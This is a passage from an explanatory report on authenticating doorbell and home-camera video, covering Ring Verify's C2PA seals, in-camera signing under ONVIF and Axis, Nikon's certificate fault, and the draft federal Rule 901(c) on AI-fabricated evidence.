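| Someone cropped, filtered or brightened it | The hash changes, even if the picture is clearer | A fresh download |
| A sharing site compressed it | The site writes a new file and often drops the manifest | The owner's original or a share link |
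| The owner downloaded it before December 2025 | Ring had not added a seal | The earliest saved copy, since Ring's has expired |
| The camera used end-to-end encryption | Ring never adds a seal that can pass | A download made while the officer watches |

Ring does not explain the last failure, but its encryption design suggests that its servers cannot hash and sign these videos before sending them out because they never have a watchable version. Owners who choose Ring's strongest privacy setting therefore get "not verified" for every recording, even genuine ones.

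TAKE should not cause the same problem. When an owner shares an old recording, her app gives Ring's servers the key while they prepare the video. TechRepublic's *Ring’s New TAKE Encryption Deletes Video Keys Without Giving Up AI Features* (2026) lists end-to-end encryption, but not TAKE, as incompatible with Ring Verify. The owner's copy is more valuable under TAKE, because she can still have Ring export a sealed video when a warrant to the company would no longer produce a readable one. The seal also makes it harder for her to alter that copy unnoticed.

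A failed check is weak evidence of a fake because genuine clips fail so often. If 95% of genuine Ring clips sent by text failed, and every generated clip failed, a failure would be only 1.05 times as likely for a fake as for a genuine clip. A detective who thought there was a 1% chance that a clip was generated should still think the chance is about 1% after the check fails.

The same failure is stronger evidence of a fake if the owner insists that she sent an untouched download. If only 10% of genuine files sent this way fail, a fake is ten times as likely to fail as a genuine file, and the chance that the video is fake rises from 1% to about 9%. These rates are invented, but they show why the officer needs to know how the file reached her before she interprets the result. Even at 9%, she should ask which encryption setting the owner uses and request another download.

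*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) explains that a missing credential could count against a file by itself only if people attached credentials to all content, genuine and synthetic, and every service along the way preserved them. Home footage is far from meeting these conditions. Epstein also warns that a file without a credential may still come from an AI generator.

### Three clips from the same street

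In the garage break-in described earlier, the neighbor downloads his 18-second clip from Ring and gives the officer the file on a memory stick. The officer's browser finds the manifest, recomputes the hash, confirms Ring's signature and shows the result "verified". This is good evidence that nobody has altered the file since Ring exported it, but she still has to establish the date and look for signs of staging.

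He then sends the same clip through a messaging app, which compresses it, changing almost every byte and probably discarding the manifest. If the manifest is gone, the checker has no signature to test, and if it remains, its hash does not match the compressed video. Either way, the result is "not verified", although the man and the garage door look the same. An app that delivered the file unchanged would preserve the seal.

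The third clip is a fake that someone made by giving a video generator a photograph of the garage and adding a Ring logo to the result. The file has no Ring signature, so it fails verification. Copying the manifest from a genuine download would not help the forger, because the hash in it would not match the fake. If he signed the file with his own certificate, it would still lack Ring's signature.

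The generator may have attached its own credential identifying the clip as AI-made. Engadget pointed out that Ring's tool cannot tell a user that a clip is AI-generated, so the officer should also open the file in a general C2PA reader. If the forger neglected to remove the credential, this might show within seconds that the clip is AI-made.

The compressed clip and the fake get the same result, so the officer can tell them apart only by asking for the original. The neighbor with a real recording can usually send it in a few minutes, but the forger has none in his account. He may claim that it expired or that he uses end-to-end encryption. Such claims are sometimes true, so the officer would check them against his account settings and the date of the event.

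### Viral clips and police requests

Gizmodo repeated a criticism from The Verge that Ring Verify does not help with the most common question, whether a security clip on TikTok or Instagram is real. The criticism is fair because people usually trim or crop a clip before posting it, and the platform compresses it again, so a genuine clip and a generated one would both fail verification. Most viewers also cannot contact the camera's owner.

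Ring Verify could make public arguments worse, because someone embarrassed by a genuine clip could run a copy from social media through it and publish the words "not verified" as if they meant "fake". Ring accurately explains that the result means only that the company cannot confirm the video's origin, but a screenshot would leave that explanation out. Separate results for a missing seal and a broken one would reduce the confusion. A C2PA checker can distinguish the two, because it finds no manifest when the seal is missing and a hash that does not match when the seal is broken.

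Police are much better placed than the TikTok viewer to verify a clip, because once they have found the owner, they can ask for a share link from the Ring app. Ring also recommends this when a clip fails verification. The officer can then download the copy on Ring's servers and check it herself. She should make sure the link leads to Ring's real site, since a forger could imitate the page. According to Ring's help pages, sharing a video also shares its Video Description, a caption that Ring's software writes. An officer should keep that caption separate from the recording, because a phrase such as "man breaks into garage" could influence someone who has not yet watched it.

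Clips sent through Community Requests should also have the seal if Ring's promise to seal every video leaving its cloud covers transfers to Axon. A department could test this with one volunteer's recording. If the seal is still intact after the transfer, an examiner could confirm years later that the stored file is the one Ring released, without relying only on Axon's log.

### Weaknesses in the standard

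The seal's reliability also depends on C2PA itself. The most detailed criticism is *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis by researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, a forensic specialist and a member of the National Security Agency. It examines version 2.2 of the standard, several checking programs and an early version of the product certification program.

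Golaszewski and colleagues found that someone could alter a trusted time stamp, and that approved checkers accepted signatures made with certificates already known to be compromised. Different checkers gave inconsistent results for the same kind of file. Someone could also make undetectable changes to the parts of a file that the hash skips. They also found that C2PA certified products without technical review, although it presents its certification program as assurance that products meet security requirements. C2PA version 2.3 and Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone have adopted some of their fixes.

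These findings matter more in a murder trial than in a porch theft case. An ordinary neighbor is unlikely to have a stolen signing key, and a crude fake will still fail verification. But a prosecutor should not present "verified" as conclusive proof, because a defense expert could try a second checker and get a different result. Ring does not provide expert testimony, so an independent examiner working from the native file would probably have to explain the disagreement.

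A different part of the standard could help with clips that messaging apps have compressed. C2PA lets companies store a copy of the manifest on a server and hide a watermark in the picture. If the watermark survives compression, an investigator can use it to find the stored manifest. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) recommends using watermarks and signed records together because a signed record holds more detail but a watermark can outlast it.

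Ring's announcement does not describe a watermark that leads back to the exported recording. Adding one could let a detective match a blurry clip sent by text message to the sealed original without first finding the owner. But a forger might copy the watermark into another video, so the checker would also need to compare the pictures. The watermark could also expose an owner who wanted to share a clip anonymously.

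### Other home cameras

None of the other large home brands appears to offer an equivalent of Ring Verify. Google uses C2PA in its Pixel phones, but that does not seal video from a Nest doorbell. ONVIF (2025), which sets standards for networked cameras, has agreed to work with C2PA on open ways to verify video, but shops and offices are more likely to benefit from that than homeowners.

Ring's page would label a genuine Nest clip "not verified" because Ring never signed it. For Nest, Arlo, Wyze and Eufy cameras, a detective has to rely on the owner's account, the company's records and a sample recording from the same model. A department that accepted only clips with a valid Ring seal would reject all video from these cameras.

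## Signing inside the camera

Ring adds its seal when a clip leaves the company's servers, so the seal cannot be used to check what happened to the video on its way to those servers. It also never works for owners who use end-to-end encryption. Device-side signing would fix both problems. The camera signs the video as it records, using a secret key that stays inside the camera. Axis Communications, a Swedish maker of networked security cameras, launched an open-source project for this in 2021. ONVIF, an industry standards group, has since written a similar method into a specification that any manufacturer can adopt. Neither was designed for battery doorbells, but together they show what a doorbell would need to do to sign its own video.

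### How a camera signs two seconds of video

Compressed video already comes in short groups of frames, each of which opens with a complete picture. ONVIF's *Media Signing Specification* (2026) builds on that structure. Suppose a camera records 15 frames a second and starts a new group every two seconds, so each group has 30 frames. For each group, the camera does the following:

1. It hashes the compressed data of every frame.
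2. It joins each later frame's hash to the hash of the group's opening picture and hashes the pair. This ties the frame to its group, so nobody can move it to another one unnoticed.
3. It puts the results in a list and hashes the whole list, which gives a single group hash.
4. It writes a short document containing the list, the group hash, the group's start and end times, a running count, and the hash of the picture that opened the previous group.
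5. It hashes the document and passes the result to protected hardware, which signs it with the camera's secret key.
6. It inserts the document and signature into the video as a data frame, which ordinary players skip.

If H is the hash function, I the opening picture and F a later frame, the entry for F in step 2 is:

H( H(I), H(F) )

The link to the previous group in step 4 makes it possible to detect when someone has cut out or reordered groups in the middle of a recording. Axis instead links each group to the next one by including the hash of the next group's first picture, which has the same effect.

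A camera's signature is reliable only if its signing key stays secret. According to Axis (2026), each of its cameras has its own signing key in a secure keystore, a tamper-resistant chip or an isolated part of the main processor. The keystore uses the key without releasing it. When the camera starts, each piece of software checks the signature on the next, so the camera runs only software that Axis has approved.

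To check a clip, a program needs the manufacturer's root certificate from a source other than the video. It uses the root certificate to confirm the camera's certificate, takes the camera's public key from that, checks the signature on each document, and hashes the frames again. ONVIF does not supply a list of trusted manufacturers, so a crime laboratory would have to collect the root certificates itself. If it installed one from the wrong source, a forger's video could pass the check.

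Unlike Ring's seal, this kind of signature also covers the time of recording, because the data the camera signs includes the start and end times of every group. Those times are only as accurate as the camera's clock.

### Lost frames and trimmed clips

If a weak connection keeps the twelfth frame of a group from reaching the recorder, the group hash no longer matches, so the program compares the surviving frames with the list one by one. It finds that 29 match and one is missing, and reports the video as authentic with missing parts. The other possible results are authentic, not authentic, and not signed. The program therefore distinguishes a missing signature from a broken one, while Ring's page gives the same result for both.

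A camera can leave out the list to save data, but then one lost frame makes the whole two seconds fail.

An investigator should be careful with the "missing parts" result, because the program gives the same result whether the network dropped a frame or somebody deleted it. Gaps scattered through a clip suggest a poor connection. If the only gap falls just as a second man crosses the lawn, she should ask for another copy.

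The effect of trimming depends on the software. Phone editors and messaging services often compress the video again, which replaces every frame and usually discards the data frames, so the result is "not signed". Other tools copy part of the original data unchanged. ONVIF's FAQ *Media Signing Add-on* explains that a clip copied this way can still be verified if the export includes the information needed to check it. This can include the camera's certificate, which some cameras send only once, at the start of the stream.

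The last moments of an exported clip may lack protection, because the signature for each group of frames arrives after the group. In the garage break-in described earlier, if the neighbor's camera signed every two seconds and the export stopped at 18 seconds, the final two seconds might have no signature. If the man forced the door at second 17, nobody could verify the most important moment. A detective can avoid this by requesting a clip that runs several seconds past the part she needs.

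A clip with a valid signature may also be incomplete. The neighbor could cut the first ten seconds, in which he hands the man a crowbar, and the rest would still pass verification. A defense lawyer would at least know from the signed times which part of the evening to ask about.

Someone who has altered a signed clip can delete all its data frames, which changes the verification result from "not authentic" to "not signed". A missing signature is therefore a reason to ask for a fresh export if the clip supposedly comes from a camera that signs everything.

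### What signing adds to the file

A 30-second clip at 1.5 megabits a second takes up about 5.6 megabytes. One common type of signature is 64 bytes long, so signing every two seconds adds 960 bytes, before certificates. The frame hashes take up much more space in total, at 32 bytes per frame with SHA-256.

| Added to a 30-second clip at 15 frames a second | Bytes | Share of the clip |
|---|---|---|
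| 15 signatures | 960 | 0.02% |
| 15 sets of times, counts and group hashes | 1,365 | 0.02% |
| 450 frame hashes | 14,400 | 0.26% |
| Total measured by Axis for its own system | 52,500 | 0.93% |

The first three rows follow from the ONVIF specification. The last uses Axis' developer guide, *Signed video*, which gives an increase of 14 kilobits a second for these settings. This increase is about 55 times the size of the signatures alone, probably because it includes certificates and other data about the camera. Signing every second raises it to 23 kilobits a second, or about 1.5% of the video.

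Few owners would notice the extra 1% of bandwidth that Axis measured, but a doorbell that runs for months on a battery also needs to save energy. Ring's newer cameras already encrypt every frame, and hashing is similar work, so the extra battery drain is likely to be small, but a manufacturer would have to measure it.

### What a cheap battery doorbell would need

The doorbell first needs its own secret key in protected hardware. Many smart home products already have one. Matter is an industry standard that lets devices from different manufacturers work together. Google tells developers that every Matter device carries a unique certificate and key pair, which prove that the product is genuine. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.5.1* notes that the standard now covers cameras and video doorbells. Matter's key does not sign video, so a manufacturer would have to add a key to do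 that. But much of the work of adding one is loading a different secret into each unit, which a factory that builds Matter doorbells already has to do.

The camera needs a clock that its owner cannot reset. Google (2025) says its Pixel phones keep a trusted clock in a secure area, separate from the one users can change, so they can time-stamp photographs even without a connection. A doorbell could do the same. As an independent check, its manufacturer could log when each clip reaches the server, which is normally within seconds of recording. If the connection was down, C2PA's standard lets someone else add a trusted time stamp later, though it would show only that the file existed by then.

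Someone also has to issue certificates and withdraw them when a key leaks. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.4.2* describes lists of withdrawn certificates that smart home systems can use to block risky devices. A program that checks video would need a similar list that stays available for as long as a case might last.

The camera's software, or firmware, matters as much as the key. An owner who could load his own firmware might make the protected chip sign anything he gave it without ever seeing the key. The doorbell therefore needs something like Axis's startup checks, plus security updates for years after the sale. The firmware also has to handle short clips. ONVIF's method normally signs a group of frames when the next group begins, but a battery doorbell goes back to sleep after 20 seconds or so, and there may be no next group. The specification lets a camera sign part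 of a group, so a doorbell could sign the last few frames before it shuts down.

Finally, the company's servers must preserve the signature. Axis warns developers to keep the signature data both when they record video and when they export it, and a doorbell company that recompressed clips to save space would lose that data. The company could keep the original and attach a C2PA record to the smaller copy, naming the original as its source. A detective who doubted the copy could then ask for the signed original.

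Because the camera signs the video before encryption, owners who choose end-to-end encryption could have verifiable clips too. Ring owners would then no longer have to choose between the strongest privacy setting and a valid seal.

### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

Nikon's experience with still photographs shows how hard it is to repair a signing system after a fault. On August 27, 2025, the company released an update that let its Z6 III camera sign pictures under the C2PA standard. On September 4, it confirmed a fault that had let Adam Horshack, a photographer, obtain a valid signature for a picture from a camera that was not certified to sign. He later got his Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airplane, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025).

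Nikon suspended the service and withdrew every certificate it had issued, but cameras that stayed disconnected from the service could still sign new pictures. The available checking tools did not look for withdrawn certificates unless the user changed a setting, so Horshack's forgeries continued to pass until he turned that check on. Nikon also told customers that the credentials on their genuine pictures were no longer proof of origin. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) reported in August that the service was still disabled.

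Buchanan (2026), in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, reported a similar problem with Android phones, including Google's Pixel, which people could get to sign forged images as genuine. Home cameras pose a further problem because the person most able to tamper with one is its owner, who may have had it for years and may also be the witness. Giving each camera its own key limits the damage from a stolen key to that camera's evidence, but a firmware fault could endanger the evidence from every camera of that model.

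If a doorbell company withdrew its certificates while several burglary cases were waiting for trial, all its clips would fail a strict check, including the genuine ones. ONVIF recommends testing whether a certificate was valid on the date of the recording, which keeps old evidence usable after a certificate expires. But the camera supplies that date, and someone with a stolen key could write an earlier one. Checking and hashing each clip on the day it arrives also helps here. A clip whose hash the police recorded in 2026 cannot have been forged with a key that leaked in 2028. This would not have helped with Nikon's fault, which was there from the first day of the service.

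### A real camera and a false scene

Even a perfectly secure signing key would not show that the scene in front of the lens was real. ONVIF's specification guarantees only that nobody has changed the video since the device transmitted it. In its FAQ, ONVIF goes further and describes proof that video is unaltered since it left the camera's sensor, but the specification does not support that claim. The camera signs video after compressing it, so anything that enters the picture before then gets a valid signature.

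A camera that signs its video signs whatever it films, including a generated clip playing on a screen in front of it. As of December 2026, Sony's depth test against this trick covered only still pictures. The trick is somewhat harder with a doorbell, because the screen has to fill a very wide view without covering the familiar edge of the porch. Some doorbells also use radar to measure how far away a visitor is. If the camera signed the radar readings along with the picture, a flat screen would be easier to detect. None of this would expose a staged break-in, so an officer would still need footage from a second camera, such as one on the corner.

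Axis nevertheless says its signatures can prove that video is authentic without proof of the chain of custody. This is true of changes made after the camera signed the file, but the claim is too strong for a criminal case, in which the defense may ask who had access to the camera, who chose the start and end of the clip, and who was standing on the porch. ONVIF (2026) more modestly describes its own method as a supplement to chain of custody, not a replacement.

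### Privacy and redaction

A signature that identifies the individual camera would be the most useful kind to a detective, but it could also expose an owner who wants to remain anonymous. Suppose a woman records a neighborhood gang from her window and posts the clip without her name. ONVIF's format has fields for the manufacturer, the firmware version and the serial number. Even if the manufacturer leaves the serial number blank, the camera's certificate links every clip from that camera. Anyone she had sent a clip under her own name could match it to the anonymous one, and the company might be able to connect the certificate to her account.

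Google chose a different design for photographs. Lynch and Hanna (2025), writing for the company, explain that the Pixel 10 manages its certificates so that nobody can link pictures to one another or to the person who took them. A doorbell clip signed this way would show that a genuine camera of a certain make recorded it, but not which one. The owner could still show which camera it was by opening her event list for an officer. This seems the better default for home cameras, since most clips never become evidence and an owner who wants to help police can identify herself.

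Police may blur a child's face or a license plate before releasing a doorbell clip to the public, which changes the frames and breaks the camera's signature. They should keep the signed original and release the blurred copy with a C2PA record that lists the edits and identifies the original, so that a court could compare the two. C2PA also lets software remove a single statement, such as the device details, from a record and note the removal in a new one, or encrypt the statement so that only some people can read it. ONVIF's format is less flexible because the serial number is part of the signed document, and deleting it invalidates the document.

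### Products, mandates and cost

Most of the signing products announced in 2026 were for professional photographers. In May, Canon (2026) began introducing a system for news organizations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa that issues certificates and trusted time stamps for two camera models. In November, *This prototype camera is fighting the good fight against AI photography* (Hively, 2026) described a prototype that embeds cryptographic proof of origin in every photograph.

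Security video is further behind. ONVIF published a near-final version of its signing standard on August 26, 2026, and expects to finish it by the end of the year, so no product can yet claim to meet it. The standard covers pictures but not sound. To conform, a product must also meet one of ONVIF's existing profiles, which set basic functions for networked cameras, so a doorbell that works only through its maker's own app would need more changes. Axis cameras have offered signing for years, but it is off by default, and turning it on after a burglary does not sign the video already recorded.

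California has come closest to a mandate. AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI legislation, defines a capture device as anything that can record photographs, audio or video. The definition does not mention doorbells but appears to include them. For devices first produced for sale in the state from January 1, 2028, manufacturers must by default embed hidden information giving the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date. They must also let users choose whether to include it. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day counts as a new violation.

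The law does not expressly require a cryptographic signature for this information, and a forger can type a manufacturer's name and a date into ordinary metadata. Manufacturers have to comply only as far as is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted standards. A doorbell model already on sale in 2027 might remain exempt, depending on how a court interprets "first produced".

Another part of the law may help home footage more. From January 2027, large online platforms may not knowingly strip standard provenance data or digital signatures from uploads if they can technically avoid it. The rule covers messaging services only if users can send something to more than 100 people at once, so a clip texted to a detective could still lose its signature. The law also treats information inside a digital signature as non-personal, even when it could identify someone, so an anonymous poster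 has little protection if her camera's certificate is unique.

There is little evidence on cost. TechNet (2025), a technology industry group that opposed the bill with other organizations, warned of "higher costs for manufacturers and consumers, with little demonstrated benefit". Its members would have to pay, and outsiders cannot easily check the warning because camera makers rarely publish what their components cost. The key itself seems affordable, since inexpensive smart home devices that follow the Matter standard already carry one. Running a certificate service and supplying secure updates for many years may well cost more than the chip.

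The number of cameras already in use is a larger obstacle. Parks Associates, a market research firm, estimates that 27% of US internet households, or about 33 million homes, own a video doorbell. PetaPixel's *39% of Americans Now Have a Video Doorbell at Home* (2026) reports a higher figure, 39%, from a Reviews.org survey of 1,000 adults. The gap is too wide to be sampling error alone, so the two probably counted different groups of people. ABI Research's *CSA Announces the Release of Matter 1.5* reports that manufacturers shipped more than 140 million home cameras and doorbells in 2025.

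Updates will not bring signing to every existing camera. *Matter 1.5 Brings Camera Support, a New "Closures" Category, and More* explains that existing cameras can adopt the new Matter features only if they have enough processing power and memory and the manufacturer chooses to upgrade them. Signing would face the same limits, and some older cameras may have nowhere safe to store a key. If households replace their doorbells about every six years, and every new one signs its video from January 2028, about half of all doorbells would still be recording unsigned video at the start of 2031. On the Parks estimate, that is more than 16 million homes.

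### Owners whose cameras do not sign

Cameras that sign their video could make genuine video from other cameras easier to dismiss. Gazis and colleagues point out that signed records show where a file came from, while detection software assesses whether it looks fake. A missing signature leaves a clip's origin unknown, but a lawyer could present it as evidence that the clip is fake.

As with Ring's seal, a missing signature should count for very little while few genuine clips carry one, and for more as signed clips become common. If half of genuine clips reached the police with a valid signature and fakes never did, a missing signature would double the odds that a clip was fake. As long as people send clips by text, the share of genuine clips that arrive with a valid signature will stay well below the share of cameras that sign.

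By the time a missing signature counted against a video, the people with unsigned video would mostly be those who had kept an old camera, bought a cheap one, or rented a home where the landlord chose the equipment. They would be no more likely to lie than anyone else. They may also feel the effects before any court changes its rules, since ONVIF reports that some insurance policies now address the reliability of digital evidence. ONVIF has an interest in saying so, but insurers could plausibly start requiring proof that video is reliable in burglary claims.

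Police can limit the unfairness by recording the camera's make and model before they interpret a missing signature. If the model cannot sign video, a missing signature is not evidence that the video is fake or altered. If the model signs by default and the owner says the export is untouched, the missing signature is a reason to visit him.

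## The draft federal rule on AI-fabricated evidence

When a lawyer argues that a doorbell clip is fake, the judge has to decide how much each side must prove. The federal judiciary has drafted a rule for this dispute, Rule 901(c), but has not adopted it. The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) published the working text in May. Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, chairs the committee, which proposes changes to the Federal Rules of Evidence. The committee had concluded that a rule was not warranted for now but wanted a text ready in case that changed.

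Burglary is normally a state crime, so a federal rule would not govern most trials that use home footage. It could still influence them, because many states model their own evidence rules on the federal ones.

### Two steps and a notice

At present, a judge admits a clip if a reasonable juror could find it genuine. The draft leaves that low standard in place for most evidence and adds a separate procedure for a party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item "in whole or in part":

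1. The challenger must present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". A reasonable person has to be able to conclude from it that AI made or altered the item, so merely calling a video a deepfake is not enough.
2. If the challenger succeeds, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Otherwise the jury never sees it.

The second step gives the judge a decision that jurors now make. Suppose that after hearing both sides, she puts the chance that a porch clip is genuine at 40%. Today she should admit it if a reasonable juror could still find it genuine, but under the draft she would have to exclude it. At 60% she would admit it under either rule, and the defendant could still tell the jury that it was fake. Furman compared this to a confession that a defendant says police coerced, where the judge rules first and the defendant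 may then argue coercion to the jury.

Testimony from a witness with knowledge is the most common kind of authentication, and it satisfies the present rule. In its explanatory note, the committee predicts that such testimony "will not ordinarily" meet the higher standard, because the witness may sincerely mistake a deepfake for a genuine recording. Daniel Capra, the Fordham law professor who drafts the committee's rules, gave the example of a witness who recognizes the people in a video. A homeowner who recognizes her own porch steps is in the same position. Testimony from a neighbor who watched the burglary from her window should count for more, since her memory is separate evidence that it happened.

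The draft also applies to Rule 902, which covers items that need no witness to authenticate them. The note gives newspapers as an example, but for home footage the important items are the certificates that camera companies supply. Once a challenger had satisfied the first step, Ring's assurance that its records are self-authenticating would no longer be enough on its own, though a certificate describing the particular camera and clip could still help persuade the judge.

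A challenger would have to give reasonable notice before trial. The committee set no number of days, and a judge could excuse late notice from a party who discovered the problem after the trial began. A version that Capra circulated in September 2026 adds an exception for a party who offers a deepfake to prove that it is fake, as a prosecutor would when trying the person who made it.

The draft covers only generative AI, which it defines as a system that emulates its input data to create synthetic content. A burglary video with a neighbor's face swapped in by such a system would be covered. It is less clear whether a judge would call a genuine clip partly fabricated because its owner brightened it with an AI editor. The rule would not cover a fake made with ordinary editing software, and a defendant who could show that a clip was false might not be able to show which kind of software made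 it. Judge James Dever, who chairs the committee that reviews these proposals, asked in May why AI fakes should have their own procedure. Capra replied that they are easier to make and harder to detect than older forgeries, and that a rule for every alleged forgery would disturb settled law on, for example, social media evidence.

### Fifteen judges and one indictment

The committee did not know how often courts faced such disputes. In November 2025, after several judges asked to learn more before proposing a rule, Furman suggested a survey, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary Panel Debates AI, Deepfakes as Shutdown Continues*. The Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research arm, sent it in January 2026. It went to every federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judge and to the judges of two specialist courts, according to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026),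 a commentary on the committee's papers.

The center received 931 responses, a rate of 45%. Fifteen judges, or 1.6%, reported that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, and most of those judges had seen it once. Among judges who had never faced such a challenge, 82% would require some initial showing before considering one, much as the draft rule would. A narrow majority of that group also wanted the rules amended.

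The result is good evidence that federal trial judges rarely hear the argument. It does not measure how many fakes reach court, because a fake that nobody questioned would not appear in the answers. It also leaves out state courts, where most home footage ends up. Brinsa noted that a Virginia state judge told Law.com that family cases had become a hotbed for fabricated images.

One judge's answer described a case that would not have shown up in the statistics. A confidential informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material, and a federal grand jury in Texas indicted someone because of it. The case ended on the government's own motion, with no explanation on the docket. The fabrication came out in open court only at the sentencing of the informant, who had pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice. Nobody has shown that generative AI made the material, and Brinsa found no sign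 in the public record that a forensic examination had exposed the fabrication.

The case shows that investigators and prosecutors can act on a recording without discovering that it is false. It supports the draft rule less strongly, because the rule would not have prevented the indictment. Except for the rules on privilege, the Federal Rules of Evidence do not apply to grand juries or to applications for arrest warrants. Most defendants also plead guilty, so a fake clip could harm a defendant without any judge ruling on it. A detective who inspected the camera in person would protect an innocent suspect earlier than Rule 901(c) could.

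### Whether to wait

In May, some members of Furman's committee argued that there was little need for the rule because judges have always dealt with forgeries and offering fake evidence is already a crime. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford argued in a 2020 article that courts have the tools they need to handle deepfakes, and she still holds that view, according to Starling Lab's June 2026 summary of one of her talks.

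The threat of prosecution should deter a lawyer or witness who knows that a video is false. It won't deter a prosecutor who believes a neighbor's fake and offers it in good faith, or the neighbor who thinks nobody will find out. Furman accepted that courts had handled forgery well but thought AI fakes were different because anyone can make them easily, they are very hard to detect, and jurors find it hard to disregard a recording of a defendant doing something.

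The Justice Department's representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, worried that a special rule would invite more deepfake claims. She said a defendant might raise one at the last minute and force prosecutors to stop a trial and find an expert. Capra answered that an unsupported claim would not shift the burden. Furman was less sure, and suggested that a defendant might satisfy the first step fairly easily by swearing that he was not the person in the video.

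Shapiro also raised the opposite problem, asking how any challenger could produce evidence of fabrication if good AI fakes are undetectable. The first step might therefore be too hard for an innocent defendant who has only a flawless fake to examine, even though it might be too easy for a guilty one willing to sign an affidavit. Capra acknowledged the difficulty but pointed to evidence outside the image itself, such as the device on which an item originated or its place among other, genuine items.

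Supporters of a rule could cite two recent cases. A New York appellate court had excluded a video as a possible deepfake that had not been adequately authenticated, over a dissent arguing that the ruling made parties prove their evidence was not fake. A federal court in Virginia had accepted a witness's testimony as enough to authenticate a video despite a credible deepfake challenge. Capra believed his draft would change both results. The cases suggest that judges without a shared procedure will treat similar claims differently, though they do not show that fakes are common.

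The strongest reason to act early is that rulemaking takes years. Furman told the members in May that even if they published the draft that summer, it could not take effect before December 1, 2028. In 2024, law professor Rebecca Delfino complained that judges would go without new tools for at least three to five years, according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*. At the time, the committee rejected her proposal to have judges decide authenticity, but its draft now includes a version of the idea.

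Making the judge a gatekeeper assumes that she can do the job better than jurors can. Capra reasoned that judges will gain experience because they see many cases. The study by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier, as summarized on Legal Theory Blog, gives reason to doubt this, since legal training did not help participants recognize fabricated media. But a judge at a pretrial hearing doesn't have to rely on her eyes, because she can require an event log, a native file and an expert's explanation, and spend an afternoon comparing them.

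Furman decided against publishing the draft in May because the members were so divided. Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results*, called this a dramatic delay. The committee planned to hear from technical experts and trial lawyers in the fall.

### What OpenAI and Meta told the committee

The committee met in Boston on October 15, 2026, and began with a panel on deepfakes. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, said that AI images keep improving and that she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting them. She said there is no universal way to verify content because each company has its own watermarking system, and she expected watermarks to improve but never become fully dependable. Devin Norder, a product management director at Meta, said that anyone can now use recent models to quickly and cheaply make media that people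 cannot tell from genuine media.

Both have worked on C2PA records or watermarks, which become more valuable if detection fails, so Anderson's prediction deserves some caution, though it is consistent with the poor results of the detectors described earlier. The other panelists included the digital forensics specialist Hany Farid and a representative of the federal defender system.

If Anderson is right, the first step of the draft cannot depend on analyzing the picture. In his September memo, Capra had proposed adding eight examples to the note of facts that could support a challenge. Brinsa lists them:

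- missing or anomalous metadata
- inconsistent timestamps
- unexplained edits or compression artifacts
- no native file when a party offers a derivative
- gaps in the chain of custody that leave room for tampering
- glitches in the sound or its synchronization
- known use of generative AI tools by the party offering the item
- independent evidence that contradicts it

Most of these concern a file's history, so the list is workable even for a fake with no visible flaws. But it fits home footage badly. A genuine clip that a neighbor texts usually has missing metadata, fresh compression, no native file and a gap before police received it. If any one of those facts were enough, a defendant could send almost every such clip to the second step. The judge should discount a fact that is about as common in genuine clips as in fakes. She should also give the neighbor a chance to produce the native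 file before treating its absence as suspicious.

The October meeting did not produce an approved rule, and five days later Brinsa still described Rule 901(c) as a working draft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the broader AI project because of the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking compared with the technology, and the difficulty of defining AI. The parent committee next meets on January 5, 2027, according to PRIA's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. Furman expected the fall conference to delay the rule by another year, so the earliest realistic date for a federal rule is now December 2029.

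### Louisiana's different duty

Louisiana already requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before offering it in court, under Act 250 of 2025, which took effect on August 1 of that year. A lawyer who offers evidence that they knew or should have known was false or artificially manipulated, without disclosing this, can face contempt proceedings and professional discipline.

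The federal draft rule applies only after the other side produces evidence of fabrication. Louisiana's duty of reasonable diligence applies even without a challenge, which helps when the opponent cannot afford an expert or does not suspect a fake. It falls on the lawyer offering the video, who is best placed to ask the owner for the original. For a Ring clip, reasonable diligence ought to include requesting the native file and running Ring's free check. As such checks become easier, lawyers who skip them will find it harder to argue that they could not have known a video was fake.

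The statute does not change the standard for admitting a video, so it gives judges no new power to exclude a clip they doubt. Because it is part of the state's Code of Civil Procedure, it would plainly apply to a homeowner's lawsuit over a damaged fence, but it is less clear that it would guard against a prosecutor's mistake in a burglary trial. A state could both require diligence from the lawyer offering a clip and adopt the federal draft for clips that someone disputes.

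Canada has chosen non-binding guidance. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026), a defense lawyer's account, describes advice to judges to decide claims of fabrication on the evidence as a whole, not on the mere existence of deepfakes. The guidance refers to *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario decision that rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been manipulated. Amyda's lawyer also offered no evidence of manipulation and would have failed the first step of the American draft for that reason. Justice Mansfield, who wrote the *Amyda* opinion, attended the May meeting as the parent committee's liaison.

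### A disputed clip of the garage break-in

The neighbor's clip described earlier shows a man in a gray jacket forcing a garage door at about 9:40 p.m. on October 13. Suppose police arrested a man who lives nearby, and he accuses the neighbor of making the clip with AI after a quarrel over a fence. Suppose also that the state has adopted the draft rule word for word.

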